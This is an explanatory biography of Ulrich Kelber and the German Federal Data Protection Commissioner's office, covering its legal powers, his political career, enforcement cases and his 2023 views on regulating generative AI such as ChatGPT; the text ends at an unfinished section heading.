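# Ulrich Kelber: from SPD member of the Bundestag to Federal Data Protection Commissioner

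## What is the Federal Data Protection Commissioner, and what can the holder of the office do?

Ulrich Kelber, born in 1968, is a German computer scientist and Social Democratic (SPD) politician who sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, from 2000 to 2018. From December 2013 to March 2018 he was also Parliamentary State Secretary, a kind of junior minister, in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. He was Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) from January 2019 to July 2024.

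The abbreviation BfDI stands for both the commissioner and the authority in Bonn. The office dates from 1978. Its main task is to check how federal bodies handle personal data, and since 2006 it has also helped people who want to see federal files. The authority had more than 270 staff when it published Kelber's official biography.

Two laws define the job. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and covers companies and public authorities. It sets out people's rights over their data and the powers of every supervisory authority in the EU. The Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) covers what the GDPR leaves to Germany, including who supervises whom and how a commissioner is appointed. Only the German text of the BDSG is binding. The Federal Ministry of the Interior offers an English translation with amendments up to June 2021,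 and the Cyber Policy Portal's *Federal Data Protection Act* (2017) is a copy of that translation from late 2019.

### Whom the office supervises

Under section 9 of the Act, the BfDI supervises federal public bodies, including ministries, federal agencies, the federal police forces and the nationwide statutory health insurers. It also supervises telecommunications and postal companies, a responsibility that dates from when the federal government ran both services. For a telephone company, this covers the data it processes to provide the service, but not data such as its personnel files.

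The data protection authorities of the sixteen federal states supervise nearly all other companies, so in 2023 they, not Kelber, were responsible for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The authority of the state where a company has its main German establishment is normally in charge. State authorities also supervise their own state's ministries, schools and municipalities.

The commissioner's role in freedom of information, the other part of the title, is much weaker. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal authority for official documents, and anyone who thinks an authority has wrongly refused can turn to the BfDI as an ombudsman. The commissioner can look into the refusal, mediate and formally object, but only a court can force the authority to release the document.

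### The powers and where they stop

The commissioner's broadest power is inspection. Federal bodies, telecommunications firms and postal firms must answer the commissioner's questions and give access to their files, data and programs, according to the BfDI's website. They must also let inspectors onto their premises, but companies only have to do so during business hours. They generally cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy, though exceptions are possible in individual cases.

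Where the GDPR applies, Article 58 lists the measures the commissioner can take. The commissioner can warn a body that planned processing would probably break the law, reprimand it for a breach that has already happened, or order it to show someone their data, delete records, change a procedure by a set date or stop the processing altogether. Fines can reach 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For some breaches, including poor security, the limits are half as high. The BfDI rarely imposes fines. In 2024 it received 8,670 complaints and inquiries and imposed no fines, according to heise online's *Data protection officer prepared for data use mandate and economic oversight*.

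The commissioner cannot fine a ministry. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its authorities may fine public bodies, and Germany ruled it out in section 43 of the Act, except for public enterprises that compete in the market, which count as private bodies. The commissioner can give a ministry or federal agency a binding order, but this is harder than giving one to a company. The commissioner must normally first inform the body's own supervisors and hear their view. If the body then challenges the order in court, section 20 prevents the commissioner from putting it into immediate effect, so a lawsuit can delay the order until the case ends.

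The GDPR does not cover national security, and separate EU rules govern the prosecution of crime. In these fields the commissioner's standard tool is the formal objection (*Beanstandung*). The commissioner reports a breach to the responsible ministry and sets a deadline for a reply. The ministry must describe what it has done about the breach or reply that it sees none. For some police bodies, such as the Federal Criminal Police Office, a special law lets the commissioner follow up an objection with a binding order if the breach is serious.

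The commissioner can inspect the three federal intelligence services, raise objections and inform parliament, but cannot order them to delete files. The three services are the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which works abroad, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), which works within Germany, and the Military Counterintelligence Service (MAD). The ministry responsible (for the BND, the Federal Chancellery) can withhold information from an inspection if it finds that disclosure would endanger national security.

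The commissioner's remaining power is to give non-binding advice. Ministries consult the BfDI on draft laws that affect personal data, the Bundestag can request an opinion, and the commissioner can publish one without being asked. The commissioner also sends the Bundestag an annual activity report with findings and non-binding recommendations.

### Three complaints

Suppose a woman in Cologne has three grievances in one week. Her mobile operator's hotline has read out her call records to a former partner, an online shop based in Hamburg refuses to delete her account, and a federal ministry has passed her letter containing details about her health to an outside firm. Complaining is free under section 14 of the Act, in the English translation by the Dresden consultancy DATUREX, unless the BfDI can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

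The complaint about the mobile operator goes to the BfDI, which can order the company to check callers' identities properly and can fine it. If the operator ignored the order, the fine could be as high as 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner is responsible for the online shop, and the Federal Commissioner has no say in the matter. If the woman writes to Bonn by mistake, the BfDI has to pass the complaint on. The GDPR gives the Hamburg authority the same powers as the BfDI, so it can order the deletion and impose a fine just as large.

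The BfDI also handles the woman's complaint about the ministry. Its strongest measure against the ministry is an order, for example a ban on passing such letters to the firm. The ministry could challenge the order before the Administrative Court in Cologne and continue passing them on in the meantime. If the BND had mishandled her letter, the commissioner could only have objected. In the ministry's case and the two GDPR cases against companies, the woman can sue the supervisory authority if it leaves her without news for three months.

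### Election, term and independence

Under Section 11 of the Act, the Federal Government proposes a candidate and the Bundestag votes without debate. If more than half of the Bundestag's total membership votes for the candidate, the Federal President makes the appointment. The term is five years, and the Bundestag can re-elect a commissioner once. Candidates must be at least 35, know data protection law from professional experience, and qualify for either judicial office or the higher administrative service. The administrative service option opens the post to people without a law degree, such as Kelber, whom the Bundestag elected in 2018.

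The Bundestag most recently elected a commissioner on 25 June 2026, when the law professor Moritz Hennemann received 391 votes, with 122 against and 77 abstentions (Dachwitz, 2026, *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*, netzpolitik.org). A candidate needs 316 votes in the 630-member Bundestag. The governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD holds 328 seats, so it can elect a commissioner alone, but with only twelve votes to spare. Formally, the government proposes the candidate, but Dachwitz reported that this proposal came from the CDU/CSU parliamentary group. He found no public call for candidates or any other transparent procedure, although Article 53 of the GDPR requires a transparent procedure.

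If a commissioner's term ends before a successor is in place, the President of the Bundestag can ask them to stay on for up to six months. Kelber served in this acting role for the first half of 2024. His successor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, later resigned for health reasons but promised to stay until someone could take over, because she thought the post should not be vacant "even for a moment" (heise online, *Federal Data Protection Commissioner announces resignation*). Hennemann took over at the end of September 2026. The term is five years, according to Kulbatzki's *Neuer Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter* (2026).

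Until the end of 2015 the commissioner's office was part of the Interior Ministry, even though the commissioner's job included inspecting that ministry. Since January 2016 the BfDI has been a supreme federal authority, on the same organisational level as a ministry and under nobody's supervision. Under section 10, which is reproduced in the database of the surveillance-oversight project GUARDINT, the commissioner neither seeks nor accepts instructions. Federal auditors may examine the authority only in ways that don't compromise its independence. The Federal President can dismiss a commissioner only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the post, and only on a proposal from the President of the Bundestag.

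The commissioner's independence is weakest at reappointment, because a second term requires a new proposal from the government, whose ministries the commissioner has spent five years inspecting.

### Germany's seat on the European Data Protection Board

National authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where they agree on how to apply the GDPR and settle cross-border disputes. Each member state has one seat and one vote. Most countries send the head of their only authority. A country with several authorities must name a joint representative under its own law, according to the GDPR text in jusline.at's *Artikel 68 Europäischer Datenschutzausschuss*.

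Germany's joint representative on the European Data Protection Board is always the Federal Commissioner, under the first sentence of DATUREX's *§ 17 BDSG*. The Commissioner is also the central contact point, so regulators in other countries do not have to work out which German authority is handling a case. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the head of a state authority as deputy for five years. The file number for the election dates from 2018, but the Bundesrat did not elect Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, until 25 June 2021, according to its *Wahl eines Stellvertreters für den gemeinsamen Vertreter im Europäischen Datenschutzausschuss* (2021).

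The joint representative is not free to vote as he or she likes. Section 18 of the Act prescribes how the German authorities arrive at a common position:

1. The BfDI and the state authorities share what they know about the matter and give each other an early chance to comment.
2. If they cannot agree, the state authority leading the case proposes a position. Where no authority leads, the joint representative and the deputy make the proposal together.
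3. If those two disagree, the joint representative decides on the proposal, except in certain matters reserved to the states, where the deputy decides.
4. The authorities can replace the proposal by simple majority. The Federation has one vote, each of the sixteen states has one, and abstentions do not count.

So if ten states want a stricter reading of a rule than the Federal Commissioner does, the commissioner has to argue for it in Brussels. A statement by Germany's representative on the EDPB is therefore poor evidence of the commissioner's own view.

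The deputy can ask to take over the seat when the EDPB is dealing with a task on which only the states may legislate, such as schooling, or with the establishment or procedure of state authorities. The joint representative must then hand over both the negotiations and the vote, under section 17(2) in DATUREX's translation.

### The remit in late 2026

The CDU/CSU and SPD coalition that took office in 2025 wants to give the BfDI more responsibility for supervising companies and less for supervising the intelligence services.

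The coalition plans to move the supervision of companies from the state authorities to the federal commissioner in Bonn and to add "data use" to the commissioner's title. Tobias Keber, the commissioner in Baden-Württemberg, told heise online that this was "the wrong approach" because small and medium-sized firms need advice close by. He would rather strengthen the Data Protection Conference, in which the federal and state authorities coordinate. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, was also sceptical but did not rule out a federal role in some nationwide questions. Specht-Riemenschneider was willing to take on the task, though she saw no sign that the coalition also meant to give her powers under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems.

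Hennemann agrees with her about companies. At his first press conference, on 6 October 2026, he called the merger expedient and said he would expect more staff for it (Dachwitz, 2026, *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*). The states and their authorities still opposed it and preferred to improve the existing system, so Hamburg's authority supervises the Hamburg shop for now.

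The intelligence plan has gone much further. According to Rath's *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (2026), the government set out in August 2026 to concentrate control of the services in the Independent Control Council. The council already oversaw the BND and was now to take on "court-like" control of the BfV. The reform also lets both services, which previously only gathered information, act against threats, for instance by disabling state hackers' computers.

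The BfDI had used its advisory power in July, when the Interior Ministry published its draft. Leisegang (2026) reported in *Ein erheblicher Überwachungsdruck für die Gesellschaft* that the BfDI called the thresholds for surveillance too low, too vague and unconstitutional, and asked how anyone would still keep the tasks of the intelligence services, the police and the armed forces separate.

Kelber, by then two years out of office, objected particularly to the change of supervisor. In a guest article, Kelber (2026), *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*, he argued that the transfer would throw away decades of expertise and split supervision between two bodies just as the security agencies were working more closely together. He also pointed out that the Council would have no remedy if a service refused it access, and that the draft would require it to send the services its inspection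 programme two years in advance. Kelber is hardly neutral in defending his former authority, and the BfDI's own strongest remedy against the BND is an objection. The advance notice is harder to defend, since an inspector who has to announce the subject cannot make a surprise visit.

Nina Warken, the minister who heads the Chancellery, answered for the government at the first reading in September, telling the Bundestag that the reform strengthens control, according to Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed an amended version by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. Of the 120 members of Kelber's own party, 107 voted for it and one against, according to the roll call in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026).

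The BfDI remains responsible for data protection at the BND and the BfV until the new rules take effect. As Kelber reads the July draft, the BfDI would afterwards still oversee data protection at the MAD, the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and customs investigators, along with about ten other security bodies and registers.

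## How did a computer scientist and SPD politician come to the office?

Kelber was born in Bamberg but grew up in Bonn, and most of his working life has centred there. He joined the SPD in 1985, while still at school. Two years later he enrolled at the University of Bonn, where he studied computer science and biology. He received his *Diplom*, then the standard German degree, in computer science in 1993.

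In 1990 Kelber co-founded "Jugend für Bonn", a youth initiative against moving the government to Berlin, according to ZAK's *Ulrich Kelber*, a CV from a centre at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The Bundestag chose Berlin a year later, but some federal authorities stayed in Bonn, including the one Kelber would later head. IMDb's *Ulrich Kelber* lists him on the district council of Bonn-Beuel from 1989 and on the city council from 1994 to 2002. Those dates are less certain than the others because a film database is a weak source for municipal politics.

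Kelber's first job was at GMD, a public research centre for information technology that later became part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft. He then became a consultant in knowledge management at the software company Comma Soft, helping organisations record and retrieve what their staff knew.

The CVs give different dates for both jobs. According to the BfDI's CV, Kelber worked at GMD from 1993 to 1995 and at Comma Soft from 1996 to 2002. The ZAK CV gives 1991 as his start at GMD and 2001 as his departure from Comma Soft. The two GMD starting dates could both be right if he began there as a student. His leaving date at Comma Soft matters less because, according to the BfDI's CV, he only advised the company after entering parliament in September 2000. He therefore had about seven years in the industry after his degree before politics became his main job. EDPS's *Ulrich Kelber*, a speaker biography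 from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the wrong dates for his work as a consultant ("since 2002") and his election as commissioner (January 2019).

### Eighteen years in the Bundestag

Kelber entered the Bundestag on 1 September 2000, replacing Rudolf Dreßler, a fellow SPD member who had left. Germany normally fills such a vacancy with the next available candidate on the party's list for that state rather than holding a by-election, so Kelber took his first seat without having won a constituency.

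Kelber first won the Bonn constituency in 2002 and held it in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017, when the SPD fell to 20.5 percent nationally and carried only 59 of the 299 constituencies. German voters have two votes, one for a party list and one for a constituency candidate, and under the rules of the time the candidate with the most constituency votes always got a seat. A member who keeps winning a constituency therefore does not depend on a good place on the party's list, which gives them some freedom from the party. Kelber was still a party insider who chaired the Bonn SPD from 2001 to 2008 and sat on the national executive from 2009 to 2011.

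Kelber focused on the environment in parliament. He sat on the environment committee until 2005. As the SPD group's rapporteur on EU emissions trading, he worked through the legislation in committee on the group's behalf. The trading system, which started in 2005, requires power stations and factories to have an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and lets them trade these allowances with each other.

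From 2005 to 2013, Kelber was a deputy chair of the SPD parliamentary group, first under Peter Struck and then under Frank-Walter Steinmeier. The SPD was in government for the first half of this period and in opposition for the second. *Ulrich Kelber*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists his areas as the environment, nature conservation, nuclear safety, food, agriculture, consumer protection and sustainability.

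Very little of this concerned data protection, which the interior committee mainly handled in the Bundestag. Consumer protection came closest, since it covers how companies handle their customers' data. The CV that the BfDI published while Kelber headed it lists no post in data protection before January 2019. In the coalition talks of autumn 2013, the SPD still put him in the working group on the environment and agriculture.

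### In the Justice Ministry

Those talks led to a coalition of the CDU/CSU and SPD, and in December 2013 Kelber became Parliamentary State Secretary to the new justice minister, Heiko Maas. A parliamentary state secretary is a member of the Bundestag who supports a minister politically, for example by answering questions in parliament or standing in for the minister at committee meetings and public events. The post carries no vote in cabinet and ends when the minister leaves. Career officials, also called state secretaries, run the ministry's administration.

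The Justice Ministry had just taken over consumer protection from the Agriculture Ministry. This became Kelber's special field, according to *Prof Ulrich Kelber*, a CV from H-BRS, the university of applied sciences where he later taught. He had already coordinated the subject for the SPD group. The CV dates his departure from the ministry to April 2018, but the BfDI's date of March is more likely because the next government took office on 14 March.

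The Interior Ministry, not the Justice Ministry where Kelber served, led the German government's work on the GDPR and the new Federal Data Protection Act. It was also responsible for the law that made the data protection authority independent of the Interior Ministry. The Bundestag passed that law on 18 December 2014 by 456 votes to 110, according to its *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 4* (2014). Kelber belonged to the government that proposed the independence he later had as commissioner.

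The Justice Ministry dealt with personal data mostly as a consumer protection issue. It prepared a law, in force since February 2016, that allows consumer associations to sue companies for using customers' data unlawfully. Until then, people whose data a company had misused mostly had to complain to a supervisory authority or go to court themselves. The law fell within Kelber's field, though his contribution is hard to separate from that of Maas and the ministry's officials.

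### The data retention vote

The ministry's best-known work on personal data in those years, however, was a bill to reintroduce data retention. Data retention requires telecommunications companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, on all their customers, in case the police need them later. The Federal Constitutional Court had struck down an earlier German law in 2010, and the European Court of Justice had struck down the EU directive behind it in 2014. Maas had opposed a new law but gave way in 2015 under pressure from SPD leader Sigmar Gabriel. The bill required companies to store call and internet connection records for ten weeks and location data for four.

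The draft data retention bill came from Kelber's ministry, which also answered the opposition's questions about it in the Bundesregierung's *Pläne zur Umsetzung der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (2015). The Bundestag passed the bill on 16 October 2015 by 404 votes to 148. Kelber voted for it, according to the roll call in the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2015).

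His party was divided, with 129 SPD members voting for the bill and 43 against, including Saskia Esken and Lars Klingbeil, who both later led the party. All seven abstentions also came from the SPD. But none of the SPD's parliamentary state secretaries voted against the bill. Kelber and Christian Lange, who held the same post in the Justice Ministry, both voted for it.

The vote is therefore weak evidence of what Kelber thought. A state secretary who opposes a bill from his own ministry can expect to lose the job, a risk that backbenchers such as Esken did not face. Still, Kelber kept the job and helped to pass the law. In 2024, after he had left office, he called data retention "a variant of permanent surveillance" in a *Missing link* interview with heise online. Asked whether he had ever had to decide against his convictions, he replied that he had, "often and in all the offices and functions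 I have now held", because democracy requires compromise. He did not mention the 2015 vote in that answer, though it fits the description well.

### The lobbying diary

As a member of parliament and as state secretary, Kelber voluntarily kept a public diary of his conversations with lobbyists, from business groups to environmental associations. Germany had no binding lobby register until 2022, so people outside parliament usually could not find out whom a politician had met. In the heise online interview, he defended lobbying, saying that most lobbyists work honestly and present their figures, and that a politician has to listen to all sides and weigh them up. He objected to those who apply pressure through third parties or spread false claims.

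Such a diary shows who got a meeting, but not what they asked for or whether they got it, and readers have to trust the politician to enter every conversation. Still, it gave Kelber some standing on lobbying transparency. In early 2018, a few days before the CDU/CSU and SPD finished negotiating their next coalition, campaigners brought more than 34,000 signatures for a lobby register to Kelber, who was in the working group on home affairs and justice, according to LobbyControl's *Rundbrief April 2018* (2018). The register was one of the last open points in the talks, and the parties dropped it shortly before the end.

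He gave up the diary when he became commissioner. In 2024 he explained that some of his conversations in the new office were confidential and that there were legal obstacles to publishing them in the same way.

### The election of 29 November 2018

Kelber left the ministry in March 2018 and remained an ordinary member of the Bundestag. Commissioner Andrea Voßhoff's term was ending. On 28 November the government, again a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD, proposed Kelber by letter, and the Bundestag voted the next day.

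The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/68* (2018) records that 658 of 709 members cast a ballot. Kelber received 444 votes, 89 more than he needed, with 176 against, 37 abstentions and one invalid ballot. The coalition had fewer than 400 seats, so at least 45 of his votes came from outside it. The AfD had 92 seats, so at least 84 of the votes against him came from other members. The ballot was open, but the minutes list only who took part, not how they voted.

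Members of every parliamentary group applauded the result, but only one AfD member did. Thomas Oppermann (SPD), who was presiding, called Kelber combative and competent and reminded him that the separation of powers required him to give up his seat before he started in Bonn. According to the BfDI's CV, Kelber left the Bundestag in 2018, while H-BRS and the IAPP give January 2019. The later date is more plausible, since he took up the new office on 7 January.

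The SPD group was pleased with the choice of Kelber, one of its own members. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Wahl Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2018), its deputy chair Eva Högl called him a proven expert in consumer protection and data protection whom all parties valued. His career supports the claim of expertise in consumer protection much better than the claim of expertise in data protection. Högl also expected him to enforce the GDPR, although state authorities do this for most companies.

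Unlike most of his predecessors, Kelber was not a lawyer. A computer scientist can judge for himself whether a system needs the data it collects, or whether a ministry is right that something is technically impossible. But the commissioner's decisions have to hold up in court, so he would depend on the authority's lawyers more than a legally trained commissioner would.

His closeness to the government was a more serious concern. Only eight months after leaving it, he was to supervise ministries that the same parties still ran, including the one where he had served. The conflict was clearest on data retention, because Kelber would supervise how telecommunications companies handled records under a law he had voted for. This mattered less in practice because the Federal Network Agency had stopped enforcing the storage requirement in 2017 after a court ruling.

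The coalition parties had done much the same five years earlier with Voßhoff, a former CDU member of the Bundestag. Braun and Hollenstein's *Andrea Voßhoff soll neue Beauftragte für Datenschutz werden*, in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reported that the outgoing cabinet had agreed on her in consultation with the SPD. Critics doubted that she was suitable, partly because she supported data retention, which Kelber himself later voted for in the Bundestag.

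There are good replies to the objection. The office is legally independent of the government. Kelber had also had little to do with the security agencies, whose oversight is the most sensitive part of the job, since the largest of them belonged to the Interior Ministry and the Chancellery. A former state secretary also knows how ministries work. In the 2024 interview, Kelber described how officials often keep a draft secret until they have shown it to their political leadership, by which time it is difficult to change. He said this was not really new to him when he became commissioner.

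None of this guaranteed that he would be hard on his former colleagues. Only his conduct in office could show that.

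## What did Kelber do as commissioner, including on AI?

### The fine against 1&1

Kelber's best-known fine, against the telecommunications company 1&1, began with a stalking case. A customer filed a criminal complaint with the police because his ex-wife had got his new phone number from the company's hotline. That complaint led to the BfDI's proceedings, according to *German court slashes GDPR fine to less than 10 percent* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance.

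Callers to 1&1's hotline could obtain extensive information about a customer by giving only the customer's name and date of birth. Kelber's authority, the BfDI, saw this as a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires companies to secure personal data properly, and fined 1&1 9.55 million euros in December 2019. The company had cooperated, first by asking callers for more information and then by starting to introduce a new procedure in consultation with the BfDI. The authority still considered a fine necessary because the weakness had put every customer at risk, but the BfDI (2019) described the amount as being in the lower range of possible fines.

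That is only true relative to turnover. The fixed limit for poor security is 10 million euros, only slightly more than the fine.

1&1 appealed. On 11 November 2020 the Bonn Regional Court confirmed the breach but cut the fine to 900,000 euros because it found the original sum "unreasonably high", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The German authorities had agreed in 2019 on a formula for fines that started from a company's turnover. Such a formula can produce a higher fine for a minor breach at a large company than for a serious one at a small company. In the first German judgment on the formula, the court rejected its focus on turnover.

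Kelber presented the judgment as a success. He said in the BfDI's press release (2020) that no company could afford to neglect data protection any more, but the release left out the reduced amount of the fine. German law normally allows a fine against a company only if one of its managers has done something wrong, and the court accepted the BfDI's view that the GDPR does not require this. But it cut the fine by more than 90 percent. Both sides accepted the judgment and it became final, according to LexisNexis' *1&1 Telecom, German data watchdog settle on reduced EU GDPR fine* (2021). LexisNexis dates the judgment to December 2020, but the BfDI commented on it on 11 November.

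### The federal government's Facebook page

In February 2023 Kelber ordered the Federal Press Office to stop running the federal government's Facebook page. The Press Office reports to the Chancellor, then Olaf Scholz, a member of Kelber's own party, the SPD.

When someone visits such a page, Facebook's owner Meta collects data about the visit, partly through cookies. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the operator of a page can share responsibility for this with Facebook. Kelber concluded that the Press Office had to show that the processing was lawful, and that it could not. He had already told federal bodies in 2021 to close their pages by the end of that year.

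The Press Office and Meta both sued, so the page stayed online while the case was pending.

On 17 July 2025, a year after Kelber had left office, the Cologne Administrative Court annulled his order but dismissed Meta's own action on three of four points, according to the BfDI's *Judgment issued in fan pages case* (2025). The main question, according to Müller-Westphal's *Und man darf es doch* (2025), was whether the operator of a page shares responsibility with the network for what the network does with visitors' data. The judges held that only Meta was responsible for the processing in dispute. They also held that neither Meta nor the Press Office had to ask visitors for separate consent, for example with a second cookie banner, according to heise online's *VG Cologne*.

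His successor appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Münster in August 2025. Because the length and outcome of the appeal were uncertain, the authority also published a guide to using social networks lawfully (BfDI, *Fan page proceedings go into the next round*, 2025). If the Cologne judgment stands, a Federal Commissioner can do little about government Facebook pages. The Irish authority normally leads GDPR cases against Meta.

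### Health data and the charge of slowing things down

Kelber's sharpest disputes with the government over a draft law concerned the electronic patient record, where doctors and hospitals store findings for other doctors to read. The record's first version, introduced in January 2021, did not let patients choose who could see each document, so a patient who wanted to show a dentist an X-ray might also have to show them a psychiatrist's report. Kelber warned in 2020 that this would break the GDPR, but the Bundestag passed the law.

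Kelber could not stop the law, but he supervised the nationwide health insurers that had to offer the record. He warned them that following the law would breach the GDPR, and he later issued orders, which insurers challenged in court. The insurers had reason to complain, since their regulator prohibited what the law required. But EU law takes precedence over German statutes, so Kelber could not simply defer to the Bundestag.

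Electronic prescriptions drew the loudest criticism that data protection slows down digital projects. In 2022 the BfDI refused to approve a plan to let patients collect a prescription by showing their insurance card at a pharmacy. The doctors' association in Westphalia-Lippe then stopped its part of the rollout. Kelber replied that the planned interface was insecure because someone with access to a pharmacy's system could have looked up other people's prescriptions. He said a secure solution was possible. Patients could use their cards from July 2023.

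The secure version arrived, but it delayed the project by most of a year, so both sides can cite the outcome in their favor. Health minister Karl Lauterbach, also from the SPD, announced in 2023 that he wanted to end the BfDI's veto over such technical plans.

Kelber was openly unenthusiastic about TrustPid, an advertising system developed by large mobile operators and now called Utiq. It uses a customer's mobile connection to create a pseudonymous identifier, so that websites can recognise the customer without the usual advertising cookies. Kelber did not block it, because the operators asked users for consent and the law allows tracking on that basis.

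### Surveillance laws

As commissioner, Kelber argued against a new attempt to store everyone's connection data, although he had voted for a German data retention law in 2015. The European Court of Justice ruled in September 2022 that this law was incompatible with EU law. Kelber preferred "quick freeze", under which companies keep data only after the authorities have a specific reason to ask for it.

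In 2023 the government had to change the rules on when the intelligence services may pass personal data to the police and other authorities, because the Federal Constitutional Court had found the existing rules unconstitutional. Kelber complained that ministries gave his authority as little as 48 hours to comment on drafts. That is hardly enough time for lawyers to check a bill against a long constitutional judgment, let alone persuade a ministry to change the bill. A ministry can therefore avoid the commissioner's advice by sending the draft at the last moment.

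### Could Germany have blocked ChatGPT?

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI tears a hole in existing copyright and privacy laws*, the authority saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models and found that the company did not adequately protect children under 13. A leak on 20 March had also exposed users' conversations and payment details.

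On Monday, 3 April, the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* published a remark from Kelber's authority: "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany." A Reuters report carried by the US broadcaster VOA attributes the words to Kelber himself, while Vietnam Insiders, a much weaker source, attributes them to a representative. News agencies sometimes attribute a spokesperson's answer to the head of an authority, so it is unclear whether Kelber said this himself, but the remark gives the authority's position in either case.

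Kelber's remark about blocking ChatGPT was much more cautious than the opening of the Reuters report, which said Germany could follow Italy in doing so. Any block would be a matter for the states, and Kelber outlined no plans for one. His authority had asked the Italians for more information. The federal digital ministry rejected a ban, though it had no more power to decide the matter than Kelber did. When the AfD asked in parliament whether the government would block ChatGPT, the government replied in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023) that this was for the independent data protection authorities to decide.

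The state authorities had already begun to act. On 14 April, Thuringia's commissioner confirmed in TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023) that they were responsible, and they coordinated a joint examination. It was still running in November, according to *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2023) from the Cologne law firm Loschelder. OpenAI had no headquarters in the EU at the time, so the authorities of all member states were equally responsible. A move to Ireland would not have ended the German examination, which also covered the company's earlier conduct.

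No German authority announced a block on ChatGPT. In Italy, the service was back online by the end of April, after OpenAI changed its age check for new users.

### What Kelber told the Bundestag about generative AI

Kelber set out his views in a nine-page statement of 22 May 2023, the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), for a hearing on generative AI that the Bundestag's digital committee was holding two days later. He declined to answer seven of the committee's 18 questions, including whether the state should pay for computing centres, because they were outside his remit.

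Kelber started from the position that the GDPR already applied to AI. It covers any AI system from the moment a developer first uses personal data to build or train it. This includes foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their own products.

Kelber wanted developers to disclose where their training data came from and how they had selected it, for reasons that went beyond privacy. He wrote that the choice of data shapes a model's "world view" and so amounts to moderating its answers in advance, and that a buyer cannot judge whether a system is suitable without knowing what data went into it.

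Kelber was strictest about protecting children. He said their data should not go into generative AI at all, and developers should have to show credibly how they had kept it out. He suggested filtering the training data, which is difficult because text from the internet rarely reveals the age of its author or the people it describes. For children who use AI, he proposed something like the safe-search settings of search engines. He rejected compulsory identity checks because they would make anonymous use impossible for everyone.

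The most practical part of the statement dealt with requests to see, correct or delete personal data. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and gives out false information about a customer, the customer probably doesn't know who developed the model. Kelber wanted the company the customer deals with to be able to correct the error, and the developer to build and document the necessary procedures. Otherwise people would have to complain separately to every present and future operator of the same model. He also called for clear responsibilities and penalties for developers. He did not explain how a developer should remove a person's data from a model that has already been trained, which is the hardest part of the problem.

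#### The AI Act and the open letter

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Kelber supported its basic approach of setting stricter rules for riskier uses, and he thought separate rules for foundation models could make sense. He advised against tying the rules to a few fixed criteria such as a provider's size. Only months earlier, many people had believed that only a few rich companies could build powerful models, but free, open models were already casting doubt on that. Kelber named no threshold when asked at what point an application should count as high-risk.

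The final Act of 2024 follows some of this advice. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and give information to companies that build on their models. But the Act also uses the kind of fixed number he had warned about. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the European Commission can adjust the threshold.

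Kelber favoured a simple duty to label content produced mainly by AI, and expected less from technical solutions. Watermarks only work if the provider cooperates, and people can run open models without them. Cameras could instead sign genuine photographs, but a signature tied to one camera would link every picture to the camera's owner, which could endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. He expected an endless race between software that detects AI content and software that generates it.

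The committee also asked about the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Kelber agreed with its demands for strong regulation, competent authorities and liability for harm. He doubted that a pause would achieve much unless someone coordinated the work to be done during it. In response to the worry that AI systems could not be reliably controlled, he wrote that they certainly could be with suitable regulation and supervision.

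This is the weakest answer in the statement. The letter warned that even developers could not understand or predict their own systems. Making developers legally responsible for a system's behaviour does not give them the technical means to control it, and Kelber, a computer scientist, offered no technical argument.

#### Three minutes at the hearing

On 24 May Kelber joined the hearing by video and had three minutes for his opening statement. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), he used part of it to describe asking ChatGPT for his own CV. He said almost everything except his current job was invented. Kelber is a computer scientist who once worked at an AI research institution, but ChatGPT described him as a lawyer who had been an assistant to a professor. He called this ridiculous in his own case, but asked what would happen if it affected someone applying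 for a flat, a job or insurance.

Several speakers were more worried about too much regulation. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, said that smaller European companies needed their energy for new products but were putting it into compliance. Joana Cotar, a member without a parliamentary group, said that companies had also protested against the GDPR and nobody had listened.

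Kelber had already addressed part of this criticism in his opening statement. He wanted no barriers to market entry for the great majority of AI systems, which pose little risk, and he supported certification and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under an authority's supervision. He called the GDPR a good basis but said AI needed more specialised rules to give companies the legal clarity to bring products to market. He also criticised data protection law for leaving liability with the last company in the chain.

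He then offered to have his authority take on parts of AI supervision. It would have to examine AI systems that process personal data anyway, so doing both at once could avoid duplicate work. None of the members took up the offer, and nobody asked him anything in two rounds of questions.

### The European board and the question of who supervises AI

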